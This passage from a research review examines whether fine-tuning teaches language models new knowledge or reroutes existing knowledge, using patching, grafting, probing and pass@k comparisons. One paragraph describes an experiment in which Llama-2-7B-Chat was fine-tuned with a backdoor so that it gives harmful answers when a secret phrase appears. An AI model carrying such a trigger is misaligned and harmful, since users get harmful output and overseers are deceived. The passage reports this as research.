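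For each layer, they summed the effects over the tokens of the correct answer and averaged the sums over examples. They then divided each layer's average by the total for all layers to get its share.

Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with three fine-tuned versions: MetaMath-7B, trained on mathematics problems, CodeLlama-7B, trained on code, and one trained on commonsense questions. In the base model, the lower layers had the largest shares. After fine-tuning, the shares moved towards the higher layers in all three. They infer that general knowledge sits mainly in the lower layers and that fine-tuning concentrates knowledge of the task in the higher ones.

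But a restored activation contains everything that earlier layers have added, so a layer can have a large effect just by passing information on. Reporting each effect as a share of the total also hides its absolute size. If the lower and upper halves of a model have effects of 2 and 2 before training and 2 and 6 afterwards, the lower half's share drops from 50% to 25% although its effect hasn't changed. The same shift towards the upper layers appeared in MetaMath, which learned from worked solutions, and in CodeLlama, which had long continued pre-training on code. Since such different kinds of training produce the same shift, it is unlikely to distinguish new knowledge from better use of old knowledge.

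Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics with LoRA, which, like QLoRA, trains only small added matrices. They too found little relation between how much each layer's weights changed and the layer's importance, as measured by tracing. However, they measured only two of the attention matrices and left out the feed-forward blocks.

### Restoring and freezing layers

A tester can restore a layer in the finished specialised model by copying in its base weights, then measure that model's score again. Freezing a layer instead requires a new training run with that layer's weights held fixed, and other layers can compensate during that run. If the model improves just as much with layer 20 frozen, the change in layer 20 was unnecessary, but it may still have produced the gain in the original run.

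An experiment with image models shows how trusting the similarity score can go wrong. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024), Hwang, Cheung and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers on one of eight unusual image collections, such as sketches or cartoons, and tested them on the other seven. They repeated this for each collection. A model first trained on two billion captioned images lost an average of 38.1 points of accuracy on the collections it wasn't fine-tuned on.

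CKA similarity between the original and fine-tuned models dropped sharply at the second weight matrix of the feed-forward block in the sixth layer, but not at the first. The drop was larger in models with more initial training data, which also lost the most accuracy. This pattern suggested that the second matrix might be causing the loss, but when Hwang and colleagues froze it during fine-tuning, the average accuracy loss grew from 38.1 to 50.1 points. They conclude that the shift accompanies the collapse but is not a localised cause that freezing can remove.

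One possible explanation is that other layers changed more to make up for the frozen one. Restoring the component in the finished model would have shown whether the original run depended on it. The size of the collapse also varied greatly with the training settings, and the same model lost only 4.8 points with a different optimiser and a low learning rate.

#### Putting the old layers back

In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) ran the restoring test on five chat models. They fine-tuned each model on each of five datasets, which covered general instructions, school mathematics, yes/no questions and elementary science. They then replaced a few neighbouring layers at a time with the versions from before fine-tuning. A larger rise in loss on test data meant that the fine-tuned model depended more on the changes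 in those layers.

Liu and colleagues found that CKA between neighbouring layers of the starting model, not between the models before and after training, predicted which layers mattered. Restoring the layers that differed most from their neighbours hurt performance most, with rank correlations between −0.51 and −0.97 across models and datasets. The correlation nearly vanished (−0.31 to 0.15) in the plain Llama-2-7B, which had no chat training. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the largest differences between neighbours lay between the 8th and 14th of its 32 layers, whereas Li and colleagues found that the plain Llama-2-7B changed most near the output. The studies used different starting models and data, so these findings don't directly contradict each other, but they show that the layers that change most can be far from the layers that matter most.

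For a given model, mostly the same layers mattered on every dataset. This makes it hard to use the test to find medical knowledge, because layers that matter equally for mathematics and yes/no questions may just be the ones where the model is most sensitive to any change in its weights. The loss also averages over every token of the answer, so it reflects wording as well as knowledge. Restoring layers and checking which individual facts the model gets wrong would be a better test of knowledge.

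Liu and colleagues also show why freezing experiments need a control. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to give harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a secret phrase. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4 rated 35.0% of the answers to prompts with the phrase as fully harmful. Freezing the five layers that differed most from their neighbours cut this to 9.0%. Freezing the five that differed least cut it to 17.7%, so about two-thirds of the first reduction came from freezing any five layers.

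#### Training only a few layers

The opposite of freezing a few layers is to train only a few. Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama-2-7B, starting either from the bottom layer or from the top. They measured MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and AddSub, a set of simple arithmetic problems in words:

| Layers trained | MMLU, from the bottom | AddSub, from the bottom | MMLU, from the top | AddSub, from the top |
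|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.95 | 3.29 | 43.95 | 3.29 |
| 2 | 40.37 | 3.29 | 43.85 | 13.42 |
| 4 | 41.45 | 4.05 | 43.68 | 14.68 |
| 6 | 41.71 | 11.14 | 43.88 | 17.22 |

Training the top layers improved arithmetic sooner and barely affected general knowledge. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for their account of which layers hold each kind of knowledge. But the base model scored 3.29% on simple addition and subtraction, which suggests that it often failed to answer in a usable form. The top two layers may mostly have learned how to present an answer. The experiment also shows only which layers can produce a gain when trained, and the gain may arise in different layers when all of them are trained.

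Zhang and colleagues then trained all layers but penalised changes in the lower ones more heavily. This raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 60.58% with plain LoRA to 65.32%, so large changes in the lower layers were apparently not needed for this skill. Zhang and colleagues did not test the same penalty spread evenly over all layers, so the improvement may come from penalising changes at all rather than from penalising the lower layers more.

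### Patching activations between the two models

Activation patching can also compare the base model with the specialised one. Both models must receive the same prompt:

1. Run the specialised model and save its activations at a chosen layer and token.
2. Run the base model, overwrite its activations at the same place with the saved ones, and let it finish with its own weights.
3. Compute the share of the gain that the patch recovers.
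4. Repeat in the other direction, putting base activations into the specialised model.

recovered share = (S_patched − S_base) / (S_specialised − S_base)

If patching the specialised model's activations into the base model makes it answer correctly, the base model's later layers can already use those activations, so the changes to those layers were unnecessary for this answer. If patching in the other direction makes the specialised model answer incorrectly, its original answer depended on something the base activations lacked.

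Patching every token after layer 12 is the same as joining the specialised model's first 12 layers to the base model's remaining ones. Deeper patches recover more of the gain because they carry over the results of more changed layers. The layer where the recovered share jumps is therefore more informative than the layer where it is highest. The share is unreliable when the gain is small. The medical Llama that Tanwar and colleagues examined had gained 3 points, so an error of one point in the patched score would shift the share by a third.

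An early study of this kind, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024), examined entity tracking, the ability to follow the state of things in a text, such as which box holds which object. Li and colleagues summarise it as showing that fine-tuning can preserve and strengthen the existing mechanisms for a task rather than build new ones. This is a clear example of rerouting, but the prompt in such a task supplies all the facts, so the study provides little evidence about whether a medical model has learned new anatomy.

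A successful patch can be misleading for the same reason. If the specialised model retrieves a new fact at layer 10, its activations at layer 15 may already contain the answer. Patching those activations into the base model could then make it produce the answer even if its own weights don't store the fact.

Replacing a layer's vector also deletes everything that earlier layers had added to it, as Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*. The tester therefore can't tell whether the patched layer retrieved new information or just passed along what earlier layers had retrieved. Their solution, which also appeared as *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, is to copy weights instead of activations.

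### Grafting weights one token at a time

Weight grafting in its basic form copies the same weights for the whole text:

θ_grafted = θ_base + γ ∘ (θ_specialised − θ_base)

Here θ stands for all the weights, and γ has a 1 for each weight to copy and a 0 for the rest. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues searched for the smallest useful set of weights to copy. About 0.01% of the weights accounted for more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance.

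The size of a graft limits how much new knowledge it can contain. In a model with seven billion weights, a graft of 0.01% contains 700,000 weights, or 1.4 megabytes at 16 bits each. That is too small to hold a medical library, but it could hold thousands of short facts. A small graft is therefore evidence against large-scale acquisition only if it produces a similarly large gain in factual knowledge.

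Dynamic weight grafting also lets the tester choose different weights for each token:

1. Decide which parts of the model will use specialised weights at each token of the prompt.
2. Process the first token with that mixture and store what later tokens will need for attention.
3. Switch to the mixture chosen for the next token, and continue to the end of the prompt.
4. Compare the prediction with those of the unmixed base and specialised models.
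5. Repeat with the opposite choice, so that base weights replace specialised ones and vice versa.

Each grafted part works on the vector that reaches it, so grafting separates the effect of changes to that part from the effect of changes to earlier layers, which patching mixes together. If training never changed layer 10, grafting it has no effect, whereas patching its output could still improve the answer by carrying over the effects of changes to layers 1 to 9.

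#### Two ways of retrieving a new fact

Nief and colleagues taught four small models 1,000 invented facts about which actors had appeared together in a film. The models were GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 1.1 2B. Each test prompt named one actor and stopped just before the other's name, as in "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". They counted an answer as correct if the model's five most likely next tokens included the start of the missing name.

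Using specialised weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token recovered nearly all the accuracy of the fine-tuned models. Using them at every other position instead left accuracy near zero, so at least one of the two positions was necessary.

Using the specialised weights at a single position was sometimes enough to retrieve a fact, which is the evidence for the two retrieval routes described earlier. With specialised weights only at the last token, Gemma still got 53% of the facts, compared with 100% for the fully fine-tuned model. GPT-2 XL relied more on the route through the actor's name, and got 28% with specialised weights only at the name.

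These percentages depend on the set-up. Each route was weaker on its own when the researchers required the correct token to be the top prediction, or when they trained more gently and mixed in ordinary text. GPT-2 XL did much better than the other models when every token except the last used specialised weights. Nief and colleagues suspect that it retrieves some facts at other positions too.

#### Separating the facts from the task

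Fine-tuning on film facts also teaches a model the task of completing this kind of sentence with an actor's name. To separate learning the task from learning the facts, Nief and colleagues used a known weakness of language models: a model trained only on "A starred with B" usually doesn't learn to complete "B starred with". They trained one model on both orders and another on only one, so the second learned the task but not the reversed facts.

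They then grafted parts of the first model into the second at the last token. Grafting the feed-forward blocks and only the output matrix of each attention block, which determines what attention adds to the running vector, recovered nearly as much as grafting the complete attention and feed-forward blocks. Most of the recovery came from the last quarter of the layers. Without the attention output matrix, accuracy was 29% lower in Gemma and 41% lower in Llama. New facts therefore don't depend on feed-forward weights alone, even if those weights store most of the content.

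Another experiment combined three models: the base model, a "task" model trained on similar sentences about other actors, and a "relation" model that had learned the facts in the test. At the last token, the later layers used the task model's attention weights with the relation model's feed-forward blocks and attention output matrices. The mixture also used the task model's attention weights to process the actor's name. It reached 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama.

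So even when the facts were certainly new, part of the gain came from weights that had never been trained on them. Some changes added the facts to the model, and others helped it retrieve them.

### Results that would favour each explanation

Locating the useful change doesn't show what kind of change it was. Grafting late feed-forward weights into the base model might add a missing fact, or might amplify one that the base model represented too weakly. It is more informative to test whether an intervention still improves the model's answers when it can't have supplied them itself.

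| Test | Favours rerouting | Favours acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Graft weights from a control model trained on similar text without the tested facts | The base model gains almost as much as with the specialised weights | The gain appears only with weights trained on those facts |
| Patch in the average activation from other questions | The base model answers the new question correctly | Only activations from the same question help |
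| Restore the base weights of one part | The model loses trained and untrained facts alike | It loses mainly facts from the training data |
| Find the smallest sufficient graft after training on more and more facts | Its size stays about the same | Its size grows with the number of facts |
| Compare the parts that each model relies on | The same parts matter, with stronger effects | New parts supply the answer |

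The control model in the first row is probably the most useful. For the German medical model, a tester could remove every page about anatomy from the training data, train a second model on the rest and graft its weights into the base model. If anatomy scores still rose by almost 15 points, the base model must have had most of what it needed, assuming the remaining pages didn't contain the same facts. If scores hardly rose, the anatomy pages contributed something specific. That could just be a better way to access anatomical knowledge the base model already had, so the tester would also have to check what could be recovered from the base model.

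The last row is the weakest evidence, because a model can store new facts in parts that it already used for old ones, and rerouting can bring in parts that were unused. All five tests detect knowledge only when it affects the output, so they miss facts that a model has stored but does not use.

### Redundancy, mismatched parts and order

Two changes can do the same job, or each can be useless without the other. Suppose training makes two changes, and the model either answers a question correctly (1) or doesn't (0):

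| Changes present | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Restoring starts from the bottom row and removes one change at a time. If either change alone is enough to produce the answer, removing one leaves the answer the same, so both look irrelevant. Grafting starts from the top row and adds one change at a time, so both changes also look irrelevant if the answer requires them together. Using both methods can distinguish these cases, as long as some tests alter both changes at once. EAP has the same weakness as restoring. When either of two components is enough, slightly changing one has no effect, so the gradient is zero and both components score zero.

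Patches and grafts also create combinations of parts that never occurred in training, and later layers may respond to them unpredictably. Nief and colleagues saw grafted models put most of their probability on punctuation or common words such as "the", which is one reason they accepted a correct answer anywhere in the top five tokens. In Gemma, grafting part of a layer sometimes worked better than grafting all of it. A fall in accuracy may therefore come from mismatched parts rather than a missing fact.

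To measure the effect of mismatched layers, a tester could take the replacement layer from a second specialised model that differs only in its random seed. Both models have learned the same material, so any fall in the score must come from the mismatch. If the base model's layer causes a much larger fall, the difference is better evidence that specialisation changed that layer in a way that mattered.

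Finally, the credit each part gets can depend on the order in which the parts are added. The first change added gets all the credit in the column where either is enough, and the last gets it where both are needed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, adding the fifth and sixth layers from the bottom raised the arithmetic score by 7.1 points, while adding the fifth and sixth from the top raised it by 2.5. This doesn't show that the lower pair matters more, because the top four layers had already produced most of the available gain.

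Averaging over both orders would give each change half the credit in either column of the table. With 32 layers there are too many orders to try them all, but we can estimate the average from a random sample. The spread between orders shows how much the layers depend on one another.

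## Testing whether the base model already had the knowledge

Rerouting is possible only if the base model already had the information, so a tester has to look for it there, whatever grafting shows about the specialised model. The search has to be broad because a single plain question misses much of what a model has stored.

### What to try on the base model

The starting point is a list of individual facts or exam questions. For each one, the tester should:

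1. Put a few solved examples before the question. Without them, a model that has only been pre-trained may continue the text instead of answering. Several random sets of examples are better than one, because the choice of examples affects the answer.
2. Reword the question, ask for the fact in reverse and, if the exam is in German, ask in English as well.
3. Record the model's most likely answer, then sample many more at a higher temperature, a setting that makes less likely answers come up more often.
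4. Ask the question both with and without answer options.
5. Train a linear probe on the base model's activations to tell correct statements from wrong ones.
6. Repeat all of this on the specialised model. If solved examples close most of the gap between the two models, the training mainly taught the format.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples | Knowledge hidden by a wrong answer format | Facts that need a different cue | The examples narrow down the possible answers |
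| Rewording | Facts tied to one phrasing or language | Facts tied to a phrasing nobody tried | A new wording contains a hint |
| Repeated sampling | Weakly stored facts | Facts with a very low probability | Lucky guesses |
| Multiple choice | Facts the model recognises but doesn't produce | Facts for which a wrong option looks more familiar | Luck and elimination |
| Linear probe | Information that never reaches the output | Information in another layer or in non-linear form | The probe learns the answers from its own training labels |

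### Luck and failed searches

If each guess is right with probability g, the chance that at least one of k independent guesses is right is 1 − (1 − g)ᵏ. A model that can only narrow the answer to twenty equally likely candidates has a 5% chance of being right on each try. A test that requires only one correct answer in 50 tries will therefore count the fact as known 92% of the time.

Counting the correct answers is safer. A model that guesses correctly 5% of the time would get 2.5 of 50 answers right on average, and six or more right less than 4% of the time. Requiring at least six correct answers would still wrongly pass about 38 of 1,000 unknown facts. The guessing rate can be estimated from similar questions. If the model answers "journalist" for a fifth of all the people it is asked about, then giving that answer a fifth of the time for a particular journalist doesn't show any knowledge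 of that person.

Sampling can also miss knowledge the base model has, so failing to elicit an answer never proves that the knowledge is absent. If the model gives the right answer 2% of the time, all 50 samples will be wrong in 36% of cases. Fifty failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of almost 6%, and that limit applies only to the prompt used.

An ability can appear to grow on one test and shrink on another. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) trained models that match images with text, using captions that combined a category's name with its visible attributes. Median accuracy rose from 74.1% to 86.0% when the test captions contained both, but fell from 29.9% to 28.1% when they contained only the attributes. In one of the models, replacing the name in the caption lowered accuracy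 by at least 73 points, while replacing the attributes lowered it by roughly 1 to 11, so the first test mostly measured name recognition.

Multiple choice makes luck easier to correct because the number of options fixes the guessing rate. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among m options. If accuracy is a before training and b afterwards, the share of questions that should change from wrong to right by luck alone is

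(1 − a)(1 − b) / (m − 1)

and the same share should change from right to wrong. For the German Mistral model, whose accuracy rose from 49.7% to 56.3%, this comes to about 7% of the questions if all of them had four options. A list of newly correct answers would then contain about as many lucky changes as the entire net gain of 6.6 points. The true number is probably lower, since two closely related models often pick the same wrong option. Harmon and colleagues also warn that the gains left after this correction often reflect better elicitation rather than new knowledge.

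Probes need their own control. Suppose a probe learns to separate correct from wrong statements about 200 diseases and is tested on new sentences about the same diseases. It may have memorised the training labels for each disease. To check, the tester trains a second probe on a control task, in which each disease gets a random label that stays the same in every sentence about it. If accuracy is 80% on the real task and 75% on the control task, memorisation could explain most of the result. If control accuracy stays near 50%, the information more likely came from the model. Testing on diseases absent from the probe's training data is stricter still.

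### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used this kind of search to sort questions into four categories that later studies have reused. They asked Google's PaLM 2 questions about people, places and works. They put each question in ten prompts, each with a random set of four solved examples. For each prompt they recorded the most likely answer and 16 sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question.

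| Category | Rule | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most likely answer is right with all ten sets | 24% |
| Maybe known | It is right with some of them | 23% |
| Weakly known | It is never right, but at least one sampled answer is | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on facts from one category at a time and tested it on facts that were not in the training data. Apart from lucky guesses, correct answers had to come from what the base model already knew. After training on highly known facts alone, the model answered 60.1% of the maybe-known questions, 9.0% of the weakly known ones and 0.6% of the unknown ones. Training on maybe-known facts instead raised the score on maybe-known questions to 69.9%. Fine-tuning had rerouted existing knowledge, making the model better at recalling facts it had not practised.

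The "unknown" label was quite reliable. Accuracy on unknown facts outside the training data never exceeded 3.2%, whatever the model had trained on. The label was less reliable with fewer than ten sets of examples, and the model later answered more of the supposedly unknown questions.

Some facts classed as weakly known are probably unknown to the model but have common answers that it can guess. One example is the question of what kind of work Scott McGrew does. The model's most likely answers included film director and actor, and its samples included musician and the correct answer, journalist. If each guess at someone's profession has a 1% chance of being right, 160 independent samples have an 80% chance of including a correct one.

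Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pre-training and that fine-tuning teaches them to use it more efficiently. Their evidence comes from one model and short questions and answers. The model did eventually learn every unknown fact in its training data, but much more slowly than the known ones. The result shows that learning new facts this way is slow, but it provides little evidence about continued pre-training on billions of words.

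Rerouting can also make some stored facts harder to recall. Kaplan and colleagues sorted facts in the same way, using 20 prompts, and found that training only on highly known facts seemed to further suppress recall of weakly known ones.

### Latent knowledge and the speed of learning

If weakly stored facts are easier to learn than absent ones, how quickly a model learns a fact is evidence of whether the base model already stored it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tested this with medical codes. They credited the model with latent knowledge of a term if at least one of 50 sampled answers was right. For every other measurement, they used the model's single most likely answer.

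One correct answer in 50 is a weak test for professions but a reasonable one for codes. The symptom catalogue has 18,961 entries, so a model choosing codes at random would pass on about 2 of the 800 terms. Judging by the published percentages, about 61 passed. A model that guesses only familiar codes would pass more often than one choosing at random, so some of the 61 may still have passed by luck.

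Training used five rewordings of each fact and changed only small added matrices. The researchers checked every term after each of 20 passes through the data and counted it as learned the first time the model got it right, even if it got it wrong later. The learning rate for terms with latent knowledge peaked at 21.1% per pass in the second pass, and learning had stopped by the tenth. The rate for the other terms peaked at 9.7% in the fourth pass, and some were still being learned at the end. Terms with stronger latent knowledge were also learned faster, taking one pass on average if at least a tenth of the samples had been right, compared with 3.4 passes if fewer had.

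Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi estimated hazard ratios to separate the effect of latent knowledge from that of popularity. Here, a hazard ratio is how many times as likely the model is to learn a term in the next pass if it hasn't already learned it. Latent knowledge had a ratio of 2.7 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.7), and the number of diseases that the catalogue links to a symptom had a ratio of 2.4.

They call latent knowledge the strongest predictor, but the two ratios are in different units. The ratio for latent knowledge compares having it with not having it, while the ratio for disease links is per standard deviation. A term two standard deviations above the average in disease links would have a ratio of 5.9. Both ratios also changed during training, so the reported values are averages.

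The second experiment, with codes for gene functions, gives more direct evidence of rerouting. The model was trained on 400 terms and tested on 379 others that it had initially got wrong. It got 22 of these right at some point, although this training never included their codes. Almost all the successes came from the roughly 40 terms for which the model had latent knowledge, which had a hazard ratio of 13.7 (interval 4.4 to 42.6).

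Here too, the model could have succeeded by luck, because one correct answer after any of the 20 passes was enough. It was also more likely to get a code right if the code appears often in the medical literature. That would happen if the model had weak knowledge of common codes, but also if it was guessing familiar ones.

If a model learns a group of facts quickly, that is good evidence that the base model already had some knowledge of them. Learning speed can't reliably classify a single fact, because the model also learned most of the terms for which sampling had found nothing. These results come from one model and one learning rate, and a higher rate would probably speed up learning for both groups.

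### Abilities known by construction

Nobody can be certain which abilities a real base language model had, so Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built the abilities in themselves in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. These are the experiments behind the thin "wrapper" described earlier. They compiled a small program directly into the weights of some models and trained others on tasks using strings generated by an artificial grammar.

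In the main task, a model that could count how often the letter *a* occurs in a string was fine-tuned to count *b*. In some training sets, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could succeed by counting *a* as before and adding one.

Fine-tuning seems to have left the original ability largely intact. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the model no longer gave the count of a, but a linear probe could still read that count from its layers. Removing 5 to 15 neurons brought the old ability back and damaged the new one. A little further training on the original task, which Jain and colleagues call reverse fine-tuning, also restored the old ability. In the more favourable settings this took 100 to 1,000 steps, compared with about 4,500 for a model that had never specialised in counting a.

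The change was sometimes deeper. With a higher learning rate and a base model that had seen very few examples of counting b, probes recovered the old count less well. If the shortcut also failed on some training examples, the model learned to count b properly. So even in this setup, fine-tuning could build a new ability when existing ones weren't enough.

The researchers repeated the test on small models that write children's stories. They trained the models to include plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop, and then retrained them to write twists again. For comparison, they also taught twists to a model that had never seen any. One fine-tuned model and the comparison model both started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 training steps, the fine-tuned model included twists in 56% of its stories and the comparison model in 31%.

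Nearly all the published shares are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from only 16 stories, so this difference could be 9 stories versus 5. The loss figures are more reliable. The fine-tuned models' loss dropped within 30 to 300 steps to a level the comparison models never reached.

These results apply only partly to factual knowledge. They mainly show that an old ability survives fine-tuning, not that the new ability was already there. Counting is also a procedure, so a small adjustment can turn counting a into counting b, but a model can't get the arbitrary code for one symptom by adjusting what it knows about another. Jain and colleagues assume that a large pre-trained model will have some ability relevant to the new task, and this assumption fails for a fact the model doesn't know. They also limit their claims to small datasets and low learning rates,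 which mostly excludes continued pre-training.

The comparison model is worth copying. A tester who suspects that a medical model only recovered knowledge the base model already had could briefly retrain the base model on half of the facts about a disease and check whether it also improves on the other half. Giving the same training to a model whose pre-training data left out that disease would show how much improvement to expect without prior knowledge. Few testers could afford to train such a model at full size, but a small one may be feasible.

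### When style improves before knowledge

Elicitation tests assume that the score measures knowledge, but the November 2026 follow-up by Doll and colleagues suggests that a different kind of gain can be mistaken for a gain in knowledge. In their eight Qwen models, the AI judge's preferences reached 90% of their gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for multiple-choice accuracy.

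These figures come from testing 18 saved versions of each model and fitting a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. A third measure, which didn't use a judge, tracked how far the mix of words in the answers had moved from the original model's. It reached 90% after 1.9 billion tokens. The models had therefore settled into a new way of writing at about the time the judge's preferences levelled off.

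The difference is smaller than the two medians suggest. On a curve of this shape, a score that reaches 90% of its gain at 3.5 billion tokens has already made about two-thirds of that gain by 1.7 billion. The statistical evidence is also limited, because the p-value of 0.06 comes from six models, and preferences levelled off first in five of them. With six pairs, this test can't give a p-value below 0.03 even if all six agree.

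Still, someone who stopped training at 1.7 billion tokens and relied on the judge would think the medical training was nearly complete. But on tests based on criteria written by doctors, only two of the eight models scored above their originals by the end, and these two also had the clearest gains in multiple choice.

Doll and colleagues attribute the slower gains to the models learning new facts. That explanation is more likely for these gains than for the early ones, but the researchers didn't test what the original models could recall with other prompts or in English. The models could have produced the same curve by gradually getting better at recalling facts they already knew.

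### Can reinforcement learning go beyond what the base model can sample?

The largest dispute over elicitation concerns mathematics and code. It is about reinforcement learning with automatic checks, in which a program rewards the model if its final answer is correct. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model answers a problem n times and is right c times, the standard estimate for that problem is

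pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-weight base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version with 128 tries per problem. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes good solutions more likely without creating new ones, and narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

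To avoid favouring the base models, they gave them no solved examples, which should have put them at a disadvantage. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved less than 5% of the time. On a set of school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On a harder competition, the base model had one for five of six questions, and the trained model for four of six.

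#### Are the crossings real?

Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, notes that neighbouring points on a pass@k curve reuse the same answers, so separate error bars can't show that two curves cross. Yang retested four of the models that Yue and colleagues had used, on 1,000 mathematics problems. All four fell behind their base models between 25 and 74 tries, but for three the crossing could have been due to chance. The fourth crossing was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

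Limits on answer length can also create or hide a crossing, the point where the base model overtakes the specialised one as both get more tries. Base models tend to write longer answers, and an answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. With one pair of models, Chen Yang found no crossing at a limit of 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000. With the 32,000-token limit, on 1,060 fresh competition problems, two models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their base after somewhere between 11 and 63 tries, while two with seven billion weights did not. A crossing may still exist where the test found none, because in Yang's simulations some of these comparisons had only about a 20% chance of detecting one.

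The real losses came from a few problems. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 tries. After training, one model solved the first in 105 of its tries and the second in none. Most hard problems became easier, but the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer on 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve.

Small tests are weak evidence of whether the base model already had the knowledge. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning, Qwen3-14B's score rose by 2.1 points at one try but fell from 0.667 to 0.633 at 64 tries, and it calls this result decisive. The fall is consistent with solving 19 problems out of 30 instead of 20.

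*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of solution strategies and shows how training shifts weight among them, which can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k. This can explain why the pass@k curves of the base and trained models cross. But the analysis assumes that the base model already gives every strategy some weight, so it can't establish whether training ever adds one.

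#### Problems that only the trained model solves

The crossing matters less for deciding between acquisition and rerouting than the debate suggests, because the curve shows only the net change. A trained model could lose the ability to solve some old problems and gain the ability to solve some truly new ones. Individual problems that the trained model solves and the base model can't are more informative.

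Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, did this with 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights, sampling eight answers per problem in physics and mathematics. Yang split each gain into three parts:

- finishing, which means answering before the tokens run out;
- reliability, which means being right more often once finished;
- reach, which means solving problems that the base model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the reverse.

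At tight limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. When the base model had enough tokens, most of the gain came from reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four problem sets.

Even that small share shrank when Shan Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved. In a first batch of 121, the base models solved 87 when given 56 more tries. Another 22 were no longer exclusive to the trained model when both models answered again, and nine differed only in the form of the answer. Three remained exclusive to the trained models, as did two of the other 23 problems, for a total of five, or 3.5% of the 144. Yang also looked for the decisive step in 28 solutions to problems that the trained model got right more often. Readers could identify the step in 26 of them, and all 26 steps appeared somewhere in the base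 model's own answers.

This is the strongest evidence so far that such training mainly redirects what a model already knows, but it has limits. All the starting models had already learned to reason at length, so there may have been less left to add. Physics also made up very little of most models' training data, although reach was equally small in mathematics.

We would also expect training to have little reach if it can reward only answers that the model already produces. Training can also easily miss rare successes, because common methods train the model on the difference between good and bad answers within a small group. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and each group contains eight answers, 92% of groups contain no correct answer to learn from.

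One way around this limit is to make successes more frequent on hard problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond its base model's abilities. Shan Yang notes that others have reported the same result from much longer training. But two released models trained with hints gained at most 1.8 points of reach in Yang's tests.

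#### Learning from worked solutions

Supervised training can teach a model from problems it hasn't solved, because the worked solutions can contain steps it would almost never produce. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's solutions extended the range of problems a model could solve. In Chen Yang's controlled runs, four models trained by reinforcement learning fell behind their base model after about 200 tries and stayed behind up to 4,096, while a model trained on worked solutions stayed ahead throughout.

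In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe a model's reasoning as a series of switches between a few internal states. When they transplanted a reasoning model's switching pattern into its base model, the base model did better on hard problems. They suggest that training strengthens a structure the base model already had, rather than adding new abilities. Three of their four reasoning models were trained on another model's written solutions, so the suggestion applies to supervised training too. However, the transplant can itself supply part of the solution, as a patched activation can.

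A cleaner design selects problems before training, by sampling the base model many times and keeping those it never solves. PRISM, the published case examined later, includes such initially unsolved problems. The final comparison needs fresh samples from the base model, or problems it missed by bad luck will look like gains. Even then, the base model may solve a problem on the next try after failing 1,000 times. Tests of factual knowledge can remove that doubt by using invented facts, which the base model can't have seen.

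## What happens when the training facts are known to be new

To ensure the training facts are new, a tester could use events from after the base model's training data ends, but a model can sometimes guess these. An election, for example, has only a few plausible winners. Inventing facts is safer. If a tester assigns made-up towns to countries at random, a model that learns to place them correctly must have acquired the information.

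### Many new facts, little change elsewhere

Kaplan and colleagues invented such towns by building some names from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena, and making others from random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. They assigned each town to a random real country and trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 to 1 million of these facts, and the model learned all of them every time.

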